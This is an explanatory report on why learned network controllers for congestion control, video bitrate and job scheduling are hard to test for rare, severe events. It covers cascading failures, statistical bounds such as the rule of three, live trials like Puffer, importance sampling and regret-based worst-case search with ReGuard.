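# How learned network controllers behave in rare, severe events, and why such events are hard to test for

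## Learned controllers, rare network events and the limits of testing by trial

A learned controller is software that chooses its actions by a rule that machine learning fitted to data or to a simulation, rather than a rule an engineer wrote by hand. Researchers and companies have built learned controllers that set how fast computers send data, choose the quality of streamed video, route traffic, propose switching actions on power grids and drive taxis. These controllers operate on data, power and road networks, where every link, line or street has a limited capacity and trouble at one place moves load to another.

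Developers train and test these controllers mostly on ordinary days, because almost all the data comes from them. The greatest harm tends to occur on rare days when a region loses power or demand suddenly multiplies. Developers can't easily establish beforehand how a learned controller will act on such a day, partly because of how machine learning works and partly because of statistics.

### A sender that learned its own rate

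Every computer that sends data over the internet has to choose a sending rate. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets pile up in a queue at the narrowest link, which increases delay, and once the queue is full it discards whatever arrives next. The sender has to choose its rate using only the acknowledgements that come back from the receiver, because it gets no report of the link's capacity or of how many others are using it. This is called congestion control, and for decades it has been done with hand-written rules. CUBIC, the default in Linux, cuts the rate at any sign of loss.

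In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) introduced a learned alternative named Aurora. It divides time into short intervals and computes three numbers for each: how fast delay is rising or falling, how the current delay compares with the lowest so far on that connection, and how many packets it sent for each one acknowledged. The observation consists of these numbers for the last ten intervals. A small neural network takes the thirty inputs and outputs one number, *a*, which determines the action, a change in sending rate. If *a* is positive, the old rate is multiplied by 1 + 0.025*a*, so an output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 per cent. If *a* is negative, the old rate is divided by 1 − 0.025*a*. The mapping from observation to action is called the controller's policy.

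Nobody wrote Aurora's policy. It came from reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects as much numerical reward as possible. Jay and colleagues defined the reward in each interval as

$$10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss},$$

with throughput in packets per second, latency (delay) in seconds and loss as a share of the packets sent. A sender that moves 300 packets a second with a tenth of a second of delay and 1 per cent loss earns 3,000 − 100 − 20 = 2,880. Training pushes up the expected sum of these rewards over time, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The later rewards have to count for something, because the cost of sending too fast arrives only after the queue has filled. When the researchers set their weight to zero, training produced no useful policy.

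Aurora and the network form a closed loop because each action changes the network and therefore the next observation. When the policy raises the rate, queues lengthen, and the delays measured an interval later partly reflect that decision. Software that labels photographs has no such loop, since a mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next one. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) give this loop as a main reason why the usual tools for checking software work poorly on such controllers.

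Learned controllers can outperform hand-designed ones on some links. On a 30 Mbps link that dropped 1 per cent of packets at random, CUBIC kept backing off and left capacity unused, while Aurora, a learned controller, often sped up through the random losses and still avoided overshooting the link's capacity by much. Its policy exploited the fact that the random loss rate stays the same whatever the sender does, whereas congestion loss grows with the sending rate.

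Aurora was trained on a narrow range of simulated links, with bandwidths of 1.2 to 6 Mbps, delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds and random loss of up to 5 per cent. In tests the policy worked well from 1 to 128 Mbps, more than twenty times the top of its training range. It probably helped that the designers had kept absolute delays out of the observation and used ratios. Yet the policy did badly after a change that looked trivial, on a link with a delay of 1 millisecond, where packet processing in the test equipment added about a millisecond of noise that the simulator had lacked. Jay and colleagues wrote that guarantees about behaviour outside the training conditions would help adoption. They also suggested detecting unfamiliar conditions and handing over to a conventional protocol. Such a check is called a runtime monitor, and the simpler controller that takes over is called a fallback.

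### Cascades and surges

A rare event here means a condition that seldom occurs in operation and so is scarce or absent in training and test data. It is severe when the harm spreads well beyond the part that first failed. In networks, this mostly happens through cascades and surges of demand.

In a cascading failure, one component fails, its load or stress shifts onto others, and some of those then fail too. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) lists blackouts, transport congestion and disrupted supply chains as examples. When a line on a power grid trips, its current flows over the remaining lines, and any line without enough spare capacity trips in turn. *Cascading Link Failure in the Power Grid* (2010) describes how the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States grew over three hours from a single undetected line failure in Ohio. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading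 Failure Models* (2016) reports that blackout sizes have a heavy tail, which means that very large blackouts are far more common than a bell curve would suggest.

Failures in data networks can cascade from one piece of software to others that depend on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes such a cascade at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. Several copies of a program kept the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. One copy ran unusually late and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one, just as another copy was deleting old lists. This left an empty address record that the automation could not repair. A second system, which manages the physical servers behind Amazon's rented computers, needed DynamoDB to renew its hold on each server, and those holds began to lapse. Engineers restored the database's addresses after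 about two and a half hours, but by then so many servers needed renewal that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout queued another attempt. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this state. Later, health checks took healthy equipment out of service because they ran on machines that had not yet received their network settings.

The renewal jam resembles the overload that can persist after a surge in demand. In most surges, the queues drain once demand falls, but dangerous surges leave the network overloaded even after demand has returned to normal. Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages.

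*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model in which a server can handle 35 requests per time step, clients make 30, and a client program resends any request that has gone four steps without an answer. Normally, the server has spare capacity for five requests per step and nothing is resent. If a surge creates a backlog, 20 overdue requests generate an average of five resends per step, which uses all the spare capacity. The backlog from a short surge still clears. After a longer one, the server handles so many duplicates of requests it has already answered that the backlog grows without limit, even though clients are again making only 30 new requests per step. Each part of the system works sensibly on its own, since resending guards against lost messages. The failure comes from how the parts interact, and lengthening the wait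 before each successive resend is enough to eliminate it.

In the model, a load of 30 occurs both on a healthy day and in the middle of a collapse, so a controller that did well at that load on healthy days has been tested in only one of the two conditions. Testing the server and the client program separately would not have revealed the problem either.

### Why a learned policy may misbehave there

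Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, list three reasons why a learned rule may fail on inputs absent from its training. First, the mix of conditions in operation may differ from the mix in training, which is called distribution shift; inputs unlike the training data are called out of distribution. Second, a condition may belong to the normal mix but be so improbable that a finite training set barely contains it. Third, training may have fitted the rule to quirks of its particular data. All three can apply at once in a severe storm.

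Simulation alone does not fill the gap. A scenario of 30 steps with ten possible link settings at each step has 10<sup>30</sup> versions, too many to test them all. Hè and colleagues argue that nearly all randomly sampled scenarios are either easy ones in which every policy succeeds or outages in which every policy fails.

Training also gives little weight to the rare cases it does include, because it optimizes the average reward. Suppose a sender earns 2,880 in an ordinary interval but nothing in one interval out of 10,000. Its mean reward drops by 0.288, or 0.01 per cent, which is very hard to detect against the ordinary noise of training. A change to the policy that gained 1 point in each ordinary interval but caused total failure in the rare one would count as an improvement.

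A network produces an output for every observation, however strange. The training data determine the output within their range, but beyond it the output depends largely on the type of unit from which the designers built the network. Many networks use a unit called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves, for two-layer ReLU networks under certain assumptions about training, that the output soon becomes a straight line as the input moves away from the training data in any direction, and experiments with deeper networks gave similar results. If the right response happens to be close to a straight line there, the network may get it right. If the right response bends (say, "slow down gently up to a point, then stop"), the network will miss the bend. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the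 outputs of networks built from a smoother unit, GELU, also grow ever larger. The tanh units in the original Aurora level off for large inputs, so its output tends towards a constant, which, like the other two shapes, has nothing to do with congestion.

The closed loop can then make a small error large. If Aurora's output is too high by 1 in every interval, after 28 intervals the rate is double what it should have been. Meanwhile the queue fills, the observations move further from the training data, and the next output becomes even less reliable. The loop can also correct errors, and on familiar links it routinely does, but nobody has checked whether it corrects or amplifies them in an unfamiliar state.

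An experiment by Amir and colleagues shows that good results in training don't guarantee good behavior in other conditions. They trained more than 100 Aurora agents with the same design and training conditions, varying only the random seed, which sets such things as the neural network's starting weights. They kept 16 that earned high rewards and tested them on a link with very little room for queueing. The rate at which an agent started sending could be up to 8 times the link's capacity, as might happen after a sudden loss of bandwidth, whereas in training it had never exceeded 1.5 times. Seven agents coped and nine failed, and the training scores had given no sign of which would fail. Training had determined how the agents behaved on ordinary links but left their behavior in other conditions more or less to chance.

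### Unreadable rules and untried rules

A model is opaque when people cannot read its internal computation well enough to predict its actions in new conditions. Aurora's policy, for example, consists of roughly 1,500 numbers, and an engineer can print them all without learning what the sender will do when half its packets are lost. One remedy is to approximate the policy with a more readable model, such as a decision tree. Hè and colleagues object that the approximation loses accuracy in the extreme conditions where the worst failures occur, which is where engineers would most want to rely on it.

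Whether or not people can read a rule, it may be facing a condition in which it has never run. This problem affects hand-written rules too. *CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) tested BBR, a hand-written congestion controller, in the version that comes with a standard network simulator. A program generated patterns of link behaviour and, in each generation, kept and altered those that hurt performance most. After a few generations, it produced a pattern that made BBR stall permanently. Late acknowledgements had interacted with needless retransmissions after a timeout, which disrupted the way BBR times its bandwidth measurements. The automation that failed at AWS was also conventional software, and AWS described the sequence of events that broke it as unlikely.

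In both cases, readable rules made it possible to diagnose the failure. Ray and Seshan went through the simulator's code and logs and found the step that went wrong, and AWS's engineers could identify the check that had gone stale. A similar search through a learned policy may turn up only a table of weights. This is a substantial advantage for hand-written rules, but it helps mostly after a failure. It does not justify exempting the baseline heuristic (the hand-written rule with which testers compare a learned controller) from the same tests. A learned controller that had come through thousands of severe storms would deserve some trust even if nobody could read it, but it is difficult to get that many storms for a test.

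### How many storms without a failure?

Suppose that a controller fails in a severe storm with probability *p*, that *p* is the same for every storm, and that the outcome of one storm has no bearing on the next. The controller gets through one storm with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* storms in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *n* storms have in fact passed without a failure, a large *p* becomes hard to believe, since it would have made such a clean run unlikely. The usual convention rules out every *p* that would give a clean run a chance of less than 5 per cent. The largest *p* left standing solves

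$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly −*p*, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

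Showing that a controller fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 severe storms, then, takes 2,995 severe storms without a failure. A region with ten such storms a year would need about 300 years to observe that many. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 storms, and below 1 in 10 takes 29. Simulation can shorten the wait. Importance sampling, for instance, makes rare outcomes frequent in the simulator and then corrects the count, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

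A good controller can also fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the allowed rate, would get through 3,000 storms without failing only about 37 per cent of the time. After one failure, the tester needs roughly 4,700 storms in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

Kalra and Paddock did this arithmetic for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars did no worse would have taken 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. To show that they were 20 per cent safer would have taken about 11 billion miles. A larger fleet shortens these times in proportion, so a test that is impractical with 100 cars may be feasible with several thousand.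 Storms are different, because adding ten thousand copies of a controller does not make regional blackouts more frequent.

### Why the real position is worse

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to fail. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes tests of this kind as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering, with an equal chance of failure in every run as the simple starting assumption. That assumption may be accurate enough for a batch of identical components, but it mostly isn't for network emergencies.

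Many copies of one policy usually run in the same storm, so they share the same weaknesses. Suppose an operator has 3,000 clean records, collected from 100 controllers in each of 30 storms. If the copies in a storm tend to fail together, the number of independent trials is nearer to 30 than to 3,000, and the bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10, not the 1 in 1,000 the operator might have reported. The AWS outage shows the same dependence between different systems. The first failure caused the later ones in server management and load balancing, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent. Storms also come in clusters, when the season is bad or an earlier storm has already weakened the grid. Because storms differ in strength, a clean record from 3,000 moderate ones is weak evidence about one that takes out half a region. That storm may put the controller in a state that none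 of the 3,000 produced.

The system also changes while its operators wait. They update the software, add capacity and connect new equipment, and customers change their habits. The results of a three-century trial would therefore describe a controller, a network and a climate that no longer existed. A failure speeds up the change, since nobody leaves the faulty version running to collect more data. AWS, for example, switched off the address automation worldwide and undertook to fix it before turning it on again. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that each piece of test evidence about an AI system carry an expiry date and a list of the things it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. The proposal is untested, though its reasoning is hard to fault. The standard of comparison can change too. Kalra and Paddock note that the American road death rate fell from 1.73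 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Testers of network controllers combine four methods. In a live trial, they run the controller on real traffic, usually alongside a baseline heuristic, and record what happens. In a search, a program varies simulated conditions to find those in which the controller performs worst, sometimes measured by regret, the gap between the controller's performance and the best achievable under the same conditions. In a proof, a verification program either shows that every input in a stated range leads to an acceptable output or returns an input that does not. In fault injection, testers deliberately break parts of a real or simulated network and observe the response. They can try only a few combinations of faults because the number of possible combinations quickly becomes too large to test them all.

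## Video streaming: measuring rare failures by live trial and by simulation

Video streaming suits live trials better than most kinds of network control, because a bad decision freezes the picture for a few seconds without hurting anyone, and a busy site sees thousands of these freezes. Even so, researchers who streamed 13 years' worth of video in one comparison could only roughly measure how much the picture froze under each controller.

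### How a player picks each chunk

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks a few seconds long and stores each chunk in several versions, from a small, blurry file to a large, sharp one. The player downloads the chunks in order and keeps a buffer of those it hasn't yet shown. Each second of playback removes one second of video from the buffer, and each new chunk adds its own length. If the buffer runs empty, the video stalls until more arrives. Before each download, an adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm picks which version to fetch.

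Suppose that chunks last 4 seconds and the sharpest version needs 4.3 megabits for each second of video. One such chunk holds 17.2 megabits, and a 2 Mbps link takes 8.6 seconds to deliver it. A player with 10 seconds of video in its buffer can download the chunk without stalling, but its buffer then holds only 5.4 seconds, including the new chunk. If it picks the sharpest version again, playback stalls for 3.2 seconds. The harm from a greedy choice is delayed, as it is when a sender fills a queue.

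A simple baseline heuristic chooses file sizes based only on the buffer. It picks small files when the buffer is nearly empty, the largest once it holds, say, 15 seconds of video, and something in between otherwise. It is designed mainly to avoid stalls, with good reason. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025), an analysis of a large streaming service, estimates that stalls influence viewers' decisions to leave roughly a hundred times as much as picture quality does.

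### Pensieve, a policy trained in a simulator

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network trained by RL. Before each chunk, the network takes in the throughput and download times of the last eight chunks, the sizes of the versions on offer, the buffer level, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate. It puts out a probability for each version. In the simplest of the three reward formulas they tried, a chunk earns

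$$\text{bitrate} - 4.3 \times \text{seconds stalled} - |\text{change in bitrate}|,$$

with bitrates in Mbps. One second of stalling therefore cancels the reward for a whole chunk at the highest bitrate, 4.3 Mbps.

Training on real players would have been slow, so Pensieve learned in a simulator that replays a recording, or trace, of a link's throughput. For each chunk, the simulator calculates the download time from the trace, subtracts it from the buffer, adds the chunk's length and records any stall. It can simulate 100 hours of video in 10 minutes. The traces came from American home broadband and from phones on Norwegian buses and trains. In tests on traces held back from training and on a few real networks, Pensieve matched or beat the best existing algorithm, with average scores 12 to 25 per cent higher.

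The simulator simplifies in ways that matter for rare events. It assumes, for example, that a download uses all the throughput in the trace, whatever the chunk's size. On a real connection, a sender that has paused may start again slowly, so small chunks get less throughput than large ones. The recorded trace therefore partly depends on the algorithm that was running at the time. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by switching off the slow restart on their server. *CausalSim* (2022) later used more than ten months of live streaming data to illustrate the bias from judging one algorithm on traces recorded under another.

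Mao and colleagues also simplified the problem by filtering the traces. They kept only those whose throughput averaged less than 6 Mbps and always stayed above 0.2 Mbps, because outside those limits the choice of video version is often trivial. This filter is reasonable for comparing algorithms on ordinary links, but it removed near-outages from both training and testing.

### The Puffer trial

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested Pensieve with real viewers. They built Puffer, a free website at Stanford University that streams live American television, and randomly assigned each viewing session to one of several ABR algorithms without telling the viewer which. Between January 2019 and February 2020, the site streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 registered users. The main comparison ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of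 viewing, split among five algorithms. They measured picture quality with SSIM, which scores how closely the compressed picture matches the original.

| Scheme | How it chooses | Time stalled | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Learned predictor, hand-written planner | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | Hand-written predictor and planner | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | Hand-written rule based on the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
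| Pensieve | Policy learned by RL in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve no longer had a clear lead over BBA, the buffer rule. It stalled slightly less than BBA, by a margin smaller than the error bars, and its picture quality was worse. The quality comparison is a little unfair to Pensieve, which optimized for a high bitrate, while the other four schemes received the SSIM of every version and optimized for that. Pensieve had the second-highest bitrate, behind BBA.

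One possible explanation was that Puffer's viewers had different connections from those in Pensieve's training traces. Yan and colleagues tested this in January 2020 by training a new Pensieve on traces from Puffer. The retrained version did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA, so unrepresentative traces can't have been the whole problem.

The researchers designed Fugu themselves. Its neural network only predicts how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, giving a probability for each of 21 time ranges. A conventional planner uses these predictions to choose the next five chunks. The actual arrival time is known seconds after each prediction, so Fugu can learn from ordinary records of real viewing without a simulator. The researchers also trained a copy of Fugu in an emulator, where a real player downloads over an artificially throttled link. With real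 viewers, the copy did far worse than every other scheme. The emulator had also ranked the schemes differently from the live trial, and Pensieve had stalled least in the emulator.

### Heavy tails

Even with at least 2.5 years of video per scheme, the 95 per cent confidence interval on each scheme's time stalled extended 13 to 21 per cent either side of the average. Earlier papers had claimed improvements of 3 to 25 per cent based on recorded traces or live tests lasting hours or days. Yan and colleagues also cite a Facebook trial of a scheme like Pensieve, which found no change in stalling beyond the noise across 30 million streams.

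The cause is a heavy tail like that of blackout sizes, in which a few extreme cases contribute a large share of the total. Only 4 per cent of the streams on Puffer stalled. Connections slower than 6 Mbps accounted for 14 per cent of the viewing time but 83 per cent of the stalls, so they had roughly 30 times as many stalls per hour as faster connections.

The error bars were so wide because stalls were rare and because stalls and viewing times varied greatly between streams. Each scheme served about 127,000 streams. If 4 per cent of them had stalled, all for the same length of time, the uncertainty from chance would have been only about 3 per cent either way. But Pensieve's streams stalled for only about 39 hours in total, so if 40 of them had each stalled for six minutes more, its average would have risen by a tenth. Chance determines whether a scheme gets those 40 viewers, and its effect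 shrinks slowly because halving the error takes four times as much data.

This noise is also one reason Pensieve had to learn in a simulator, since RL makes progress only if a small change in action detectably changes the reward. Yan and colleagues calculated that telling apart two schemes whose true performance differs by 15 per cent takes about two years of video. Their error bars suggest that it takes even longer for stalling.

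Chance variation is much less of a problem for a large company. Yan and colleagues estimate that YouTube serves more than 60 million streams at any moment, and at that rate it delivers as much viewing as the entire Puffer comparison in about seven seconds. But stalls are common compared with many of the failures this report covers. A failure that affected one stream in a million would probably not have appeared on Puffer at all, and by the rule of three, its absence would have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 212,000.

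### Puffer after 2020

The 2019 ranking did not last. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, trained a new RL controller in simulation on Puffer traces and ran it on the site from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison covering 58.9 years of video. They grouped similar training traces into clusters and weighted each cluster in inverse proportion to its frequency, so that the controller saw more of the rare ones. It showed a better picture than BBA and stalled 81 per cent less, a difference so large that error bars of 20 per cent hardly matter. A copy trained on randomly drawn traces also did well, though the weighting helped a good deal. The trial shows that RL in simulation can produce a good streaming policy for real viewers.

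Rare samples also mattered in later work on Fugu. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) examined almost 900 days in which Puffer's operators retrained Fugu daily on random samples. Fugu stalled only about 4 per cent less than a copy that was never retrained. Random samples mostly repeat common cases, so the paper's own system discards samples that closely resemble many others and keeps the unusual ones. It cut stalling by 14 per cent with seven retrainings in nine months, though a difference of that size is near the limit of what the paper's ten years of video can detect.

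A controller that handles rare, severe conditions well on Puffer can still do badly in such conditions elsewhere. In *Into the Wild*, Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) examined 23,236 hours of Puffer viewing from March 2025 and found the two RL controllers of Patel and colleagues still ahead of Fugu, with BBA last. They then streamed to 11,156 paid viewers around the world from servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai. In that trial, the RL controllers stalled for 3.6 to 3.8 times as large a share of the time as Fugu, and BBA equalled Fugu. In São Paulo, the RL controllers stalled for more than 3 per cent of the time. A monitor might at least have detected that conditions were unfamiliar, and other researchers have tried such monitors with streaming policies.

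The new trial is small, with 510 hours of video in total and only 20 from Mumbai, and its sessions averaged under three minutes. This is too little evidence to rank the schemes reliably within one city, but a nearly fourfold gap across all four cities is hard to attribute to chance.

Between February 2019 and February 2025, the share of time that a copy of Fugu on Puffer spent stalled fell by about half, although nobody had retrained it. Hoffman and colleagues suspect survivorship bias: viewers with poor connections gave up on the site, while those with good ones stayed. Faster home connections may also explain part of the fall. To the extent that survivorship bias is the cause, a live trial with voluntary viewers gradually loses the people for whom a controller is most likely to fail.

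### Making failures frequent on purpose

Simulation can shorten the wait, and much development of streaming algorithms still happens in simulators. For example, *ReForge* (2026) develops new bitrate rules in a simulator, then checks them in a real browser player over an emulated link with no added delay or packet loss.

A plain simulation draws conditions at their ordinary frequencies and counts failures. If the true failure probability is *p*, the relative error after *n* runs is

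$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 10<sup>8</sup> runs, enough to produce about 100 failures. More frequent failures also take many runs to measure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a robot policy that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs needs about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce a hundred.

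Importance sampling draws the conditions from a tilted simulator, in which links drop more often or demand jumps higher than in reality, and then corrects for the tilt. Write *f*(*x*) for the ordinary probability of a condition *x* and *g*(*x*) for its probability in the tilted simulator. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i C_i, \qquad W_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)},$$

where *C<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 if it did not. A condition that the tilted simulator produces a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth each time. The estimate is therefore right on average for any tilt, provided that every condition that can cause a failure keeps some chance of appearing.

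Suppose that the tilt makes the one-in-a-million failure happen in 10 per cent of runs, and that each failing run carries the ideal weight of 10<sup>−5</sup>. The average is 0.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or 10<sup>−6</sup>, which matches the true probability. The relative error is $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1n)}$, or $3/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to 10 per cent after 900 runs, compared with 10<sup>8</sup> runs without the tilt.

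The weight is ideal because it is the same for every failure. But suppose that the failure has two equally likely causes, and that the tilt makes the first common but produces the second in only one run in ten million. A failure from the second cause then has a weight of 5. Nearly every batch of 900 runs will contain no such failure, so its estimate will be about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small error bar. A batch that does contain one will give an estimate more than 5,000 times too high. These errors average out over enough batches, but nobody runs that many. A good tilt therefore has to cover every way of failing, which is difficult when the tester doesn't yet know them.

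### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used machine learning to choose the tilt. They tested two kinds of RL agent in simulation. One drove a car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a humanoid figure on its feet and failed if the figure fell. After 300,000 training runs, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs, so its own record contained too few falls to learn from.

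Earlier versions of the same agent, saved during training, had fallen much more often. The researchers used records from those versions to train a failure predictor, a network that takes a starting condition and the agent's stage of training and estimates the probability of failure. To test the finished agent, they drew starting conditions at their ordinary frequencies and kept each with a probability equal to a power of the predicted failure probability. They ran the agent only on the conditions they kept and weighted the results to correct for this selection. In theory, the square root gives the smallest variance when the outcome also depends on chance after the start. Screening adds little computing time because the predictor is much faster than a run.

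Finding one failure took a median of 5 runs instead of 1,000 for the car, and 33 instead of 110,000 for the humanoid. The median speed-ups were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, speed-ups of 14-fold and 34-fold. These speed-ups are smaller because a search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to account for all of them. Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against millions of plain runs, so the predictor evidently missed few failures in these two settings.

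The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. If the early humanoids mostly fell from a crouch, the predictor will mostly select crouching starts for testing. A finished agent that has mastered the crouch but falls from a twisted stance would then look safer than it is, because the screening discards most of the twisted starts. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running plain simulation alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. But this wouldn't catch failures too rare for plain simulation to find.

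The assumption is doubtful for network controllers. An early streaming policy stalls on ordinary slow links, so its record may contain little information about how a finished policy behaves when a link nearly fails. Amir and colleagues found that even equally trained Aurora agents can differ in when they fail.

### Where the probabilities come from

Newer methods can estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a language model produces a specified output, for outputs as rare as one in a billion. They altered the model's weights until the output became common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected the estimate using the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The method needs no initial examples of the event. For one family of events with probabilities between 10<sup>−7</sup>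 and 10<sup>−9</sup>, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

A language model computes the probability of every output it can produce, so *f*(*x*) is known exactly. For a network, *f*(*x*) is the probability of a particular pattern of outages, delays and demand, and testers of network controllers have to estimate it from records in which severe patterns hardly appear.

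Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, faced a milder form of the problem. They tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding noise to its estimate of where a nearby vehicle was. In 2,000 plain simulations the truck never collided. They also tried two guided searches, each with 1,000 training runs. One produced collisions in 95 per cent of 300 runs, mostly by repeating a single pattern of noise. The other produced nine collisions, which were more varied and more probable. The researchers assumed a distribution for the noise rather than measuring it in real sensors. They meant it as an upper limit, reasoning that any sensor that met the specification would do no worse. That reasoning works for a part that a manufacturer can inspect and reject, but not for a storm, because an operator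 can't limit how severe it will be.

Any error in *f*(*x*) carries over into the estimated failure rate. Suppose a controller fails only when two links are down together, and each is down 0.1 per cent of the time. A simulator that treats the outages as independent gives a double outage a probability of one in a million, and 900 well-tilted runs are enough to estimate that figure to within 10 per cent. If storms take out both links together 0.01 per cent of the time, the true failure rate is about a hundred times higher, and further runs will only narrow the estimate around the wrong value. Small errors also compound over time. If a model understates the probability of each step in a 100-step trace by 5 per cent, it understates the probability of the whole trace by a factor of more than 100. Any condition the model leaves out, such as the near-outages that Pensieve's designers filtered from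 their traces, has a weight of zero under any tilt.

Operators can still use these methods to estimate how often a controller fails when a double outage occurs, and keep the much less certain frequency of double outages as a separate number. They can also compare two controllers under the same assumed conditions. A search for the worst case, such as the one Hè and colleagues later ran on Pensieve, does not need the probabilities, but it does not give a failure rate.

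## Searching for the worst avoidable failure: the ReGuard experiments

Hè and colleagues ran their worst-case search with ReGuard, a system that looks for conditions in which a learned controller falls far short of what was achievable. ReGuard then turns its findings into simple rules that correct the controller while it runs. The researchers tested it on three controllers: Pensieve, the video policy trained in simulation; Sage, which sets sending rates; and Park, which assigns incoming jobs to servers.

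### A sender that brakes too hard

Sage learned congestion control from records of hand-written controllers at work. On standard benchmarks, it averages higher throughput and lower delay than the hand-written BBR. But Hè and colleagues found a scenario in which a fast link occasionally dropped packets. BBR kept the link nearly full, while Sage backed off sharply after the losses and got 94 per cent less throughput.

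A trace with sudden drops in bandwidth shows how slowly Sage recovers. A sender's congestion window is the amount of unacknowledged data it may have in transit. When the link fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and needed about nine seconds to regain half the old size. BBR also cut its window, but regained half of it within 50 milliseconds. Such a fast recovery isn't clearly right, because BBR's window averaged 1,097 packets over the next second. A 5 Mbps link needs about 2.5 seconds to deliver that many, so a long queue could have built up if the drop had lasted. Sage's slow recovery is harder to defend because its window stayed small even after the bandwidth had returned. When the longest drop ended, BBR's window passed 1,000 packets within a second, while Sage's took almost two seconds to pass 100.

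To fix this, Hè and colleagues trained Sage further on difficult scenarios, but this recovered only part of the lost throughput and made Sage worse on an ordinary benchmark where it had done well. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so an adjustment that makes Sage send more aggressively on lossy links can also change its behaviour on all other links.

### Why low reward is the wrong target

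A search program needs a score to maximize. If the score measures only how badly the controller performs, the program will soon end up switching the link off. Every controller fails on a dead link, so the result gives no information about the one being tested.

ReGuard scores each scenario by regret instead. Write *e* for a scenario, meaning a sequence of network conditions over time, and *J*(π; *e*) for the total reward that a policy π can expect in it. The regret is

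$$R(e) = J(\text{best reference}; e) - J(\text{controller}; e),$$

where the best reference is whichever comparison policy does best in that same scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is the number of megabits delivered in ten seconds:

| Scenario | Learned controller | Best reference | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly dead link (0.1 Mbps) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Fast link with brief losses (150 Mbps) | 84 | 1,400 | 1,316 |

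A search for the lowest reward selects the dead link, where even a perfect controller could have delivered only one megabit. The controller left almost all of the fast link's capacity unused, so a search for the highest regret selects that link instead.

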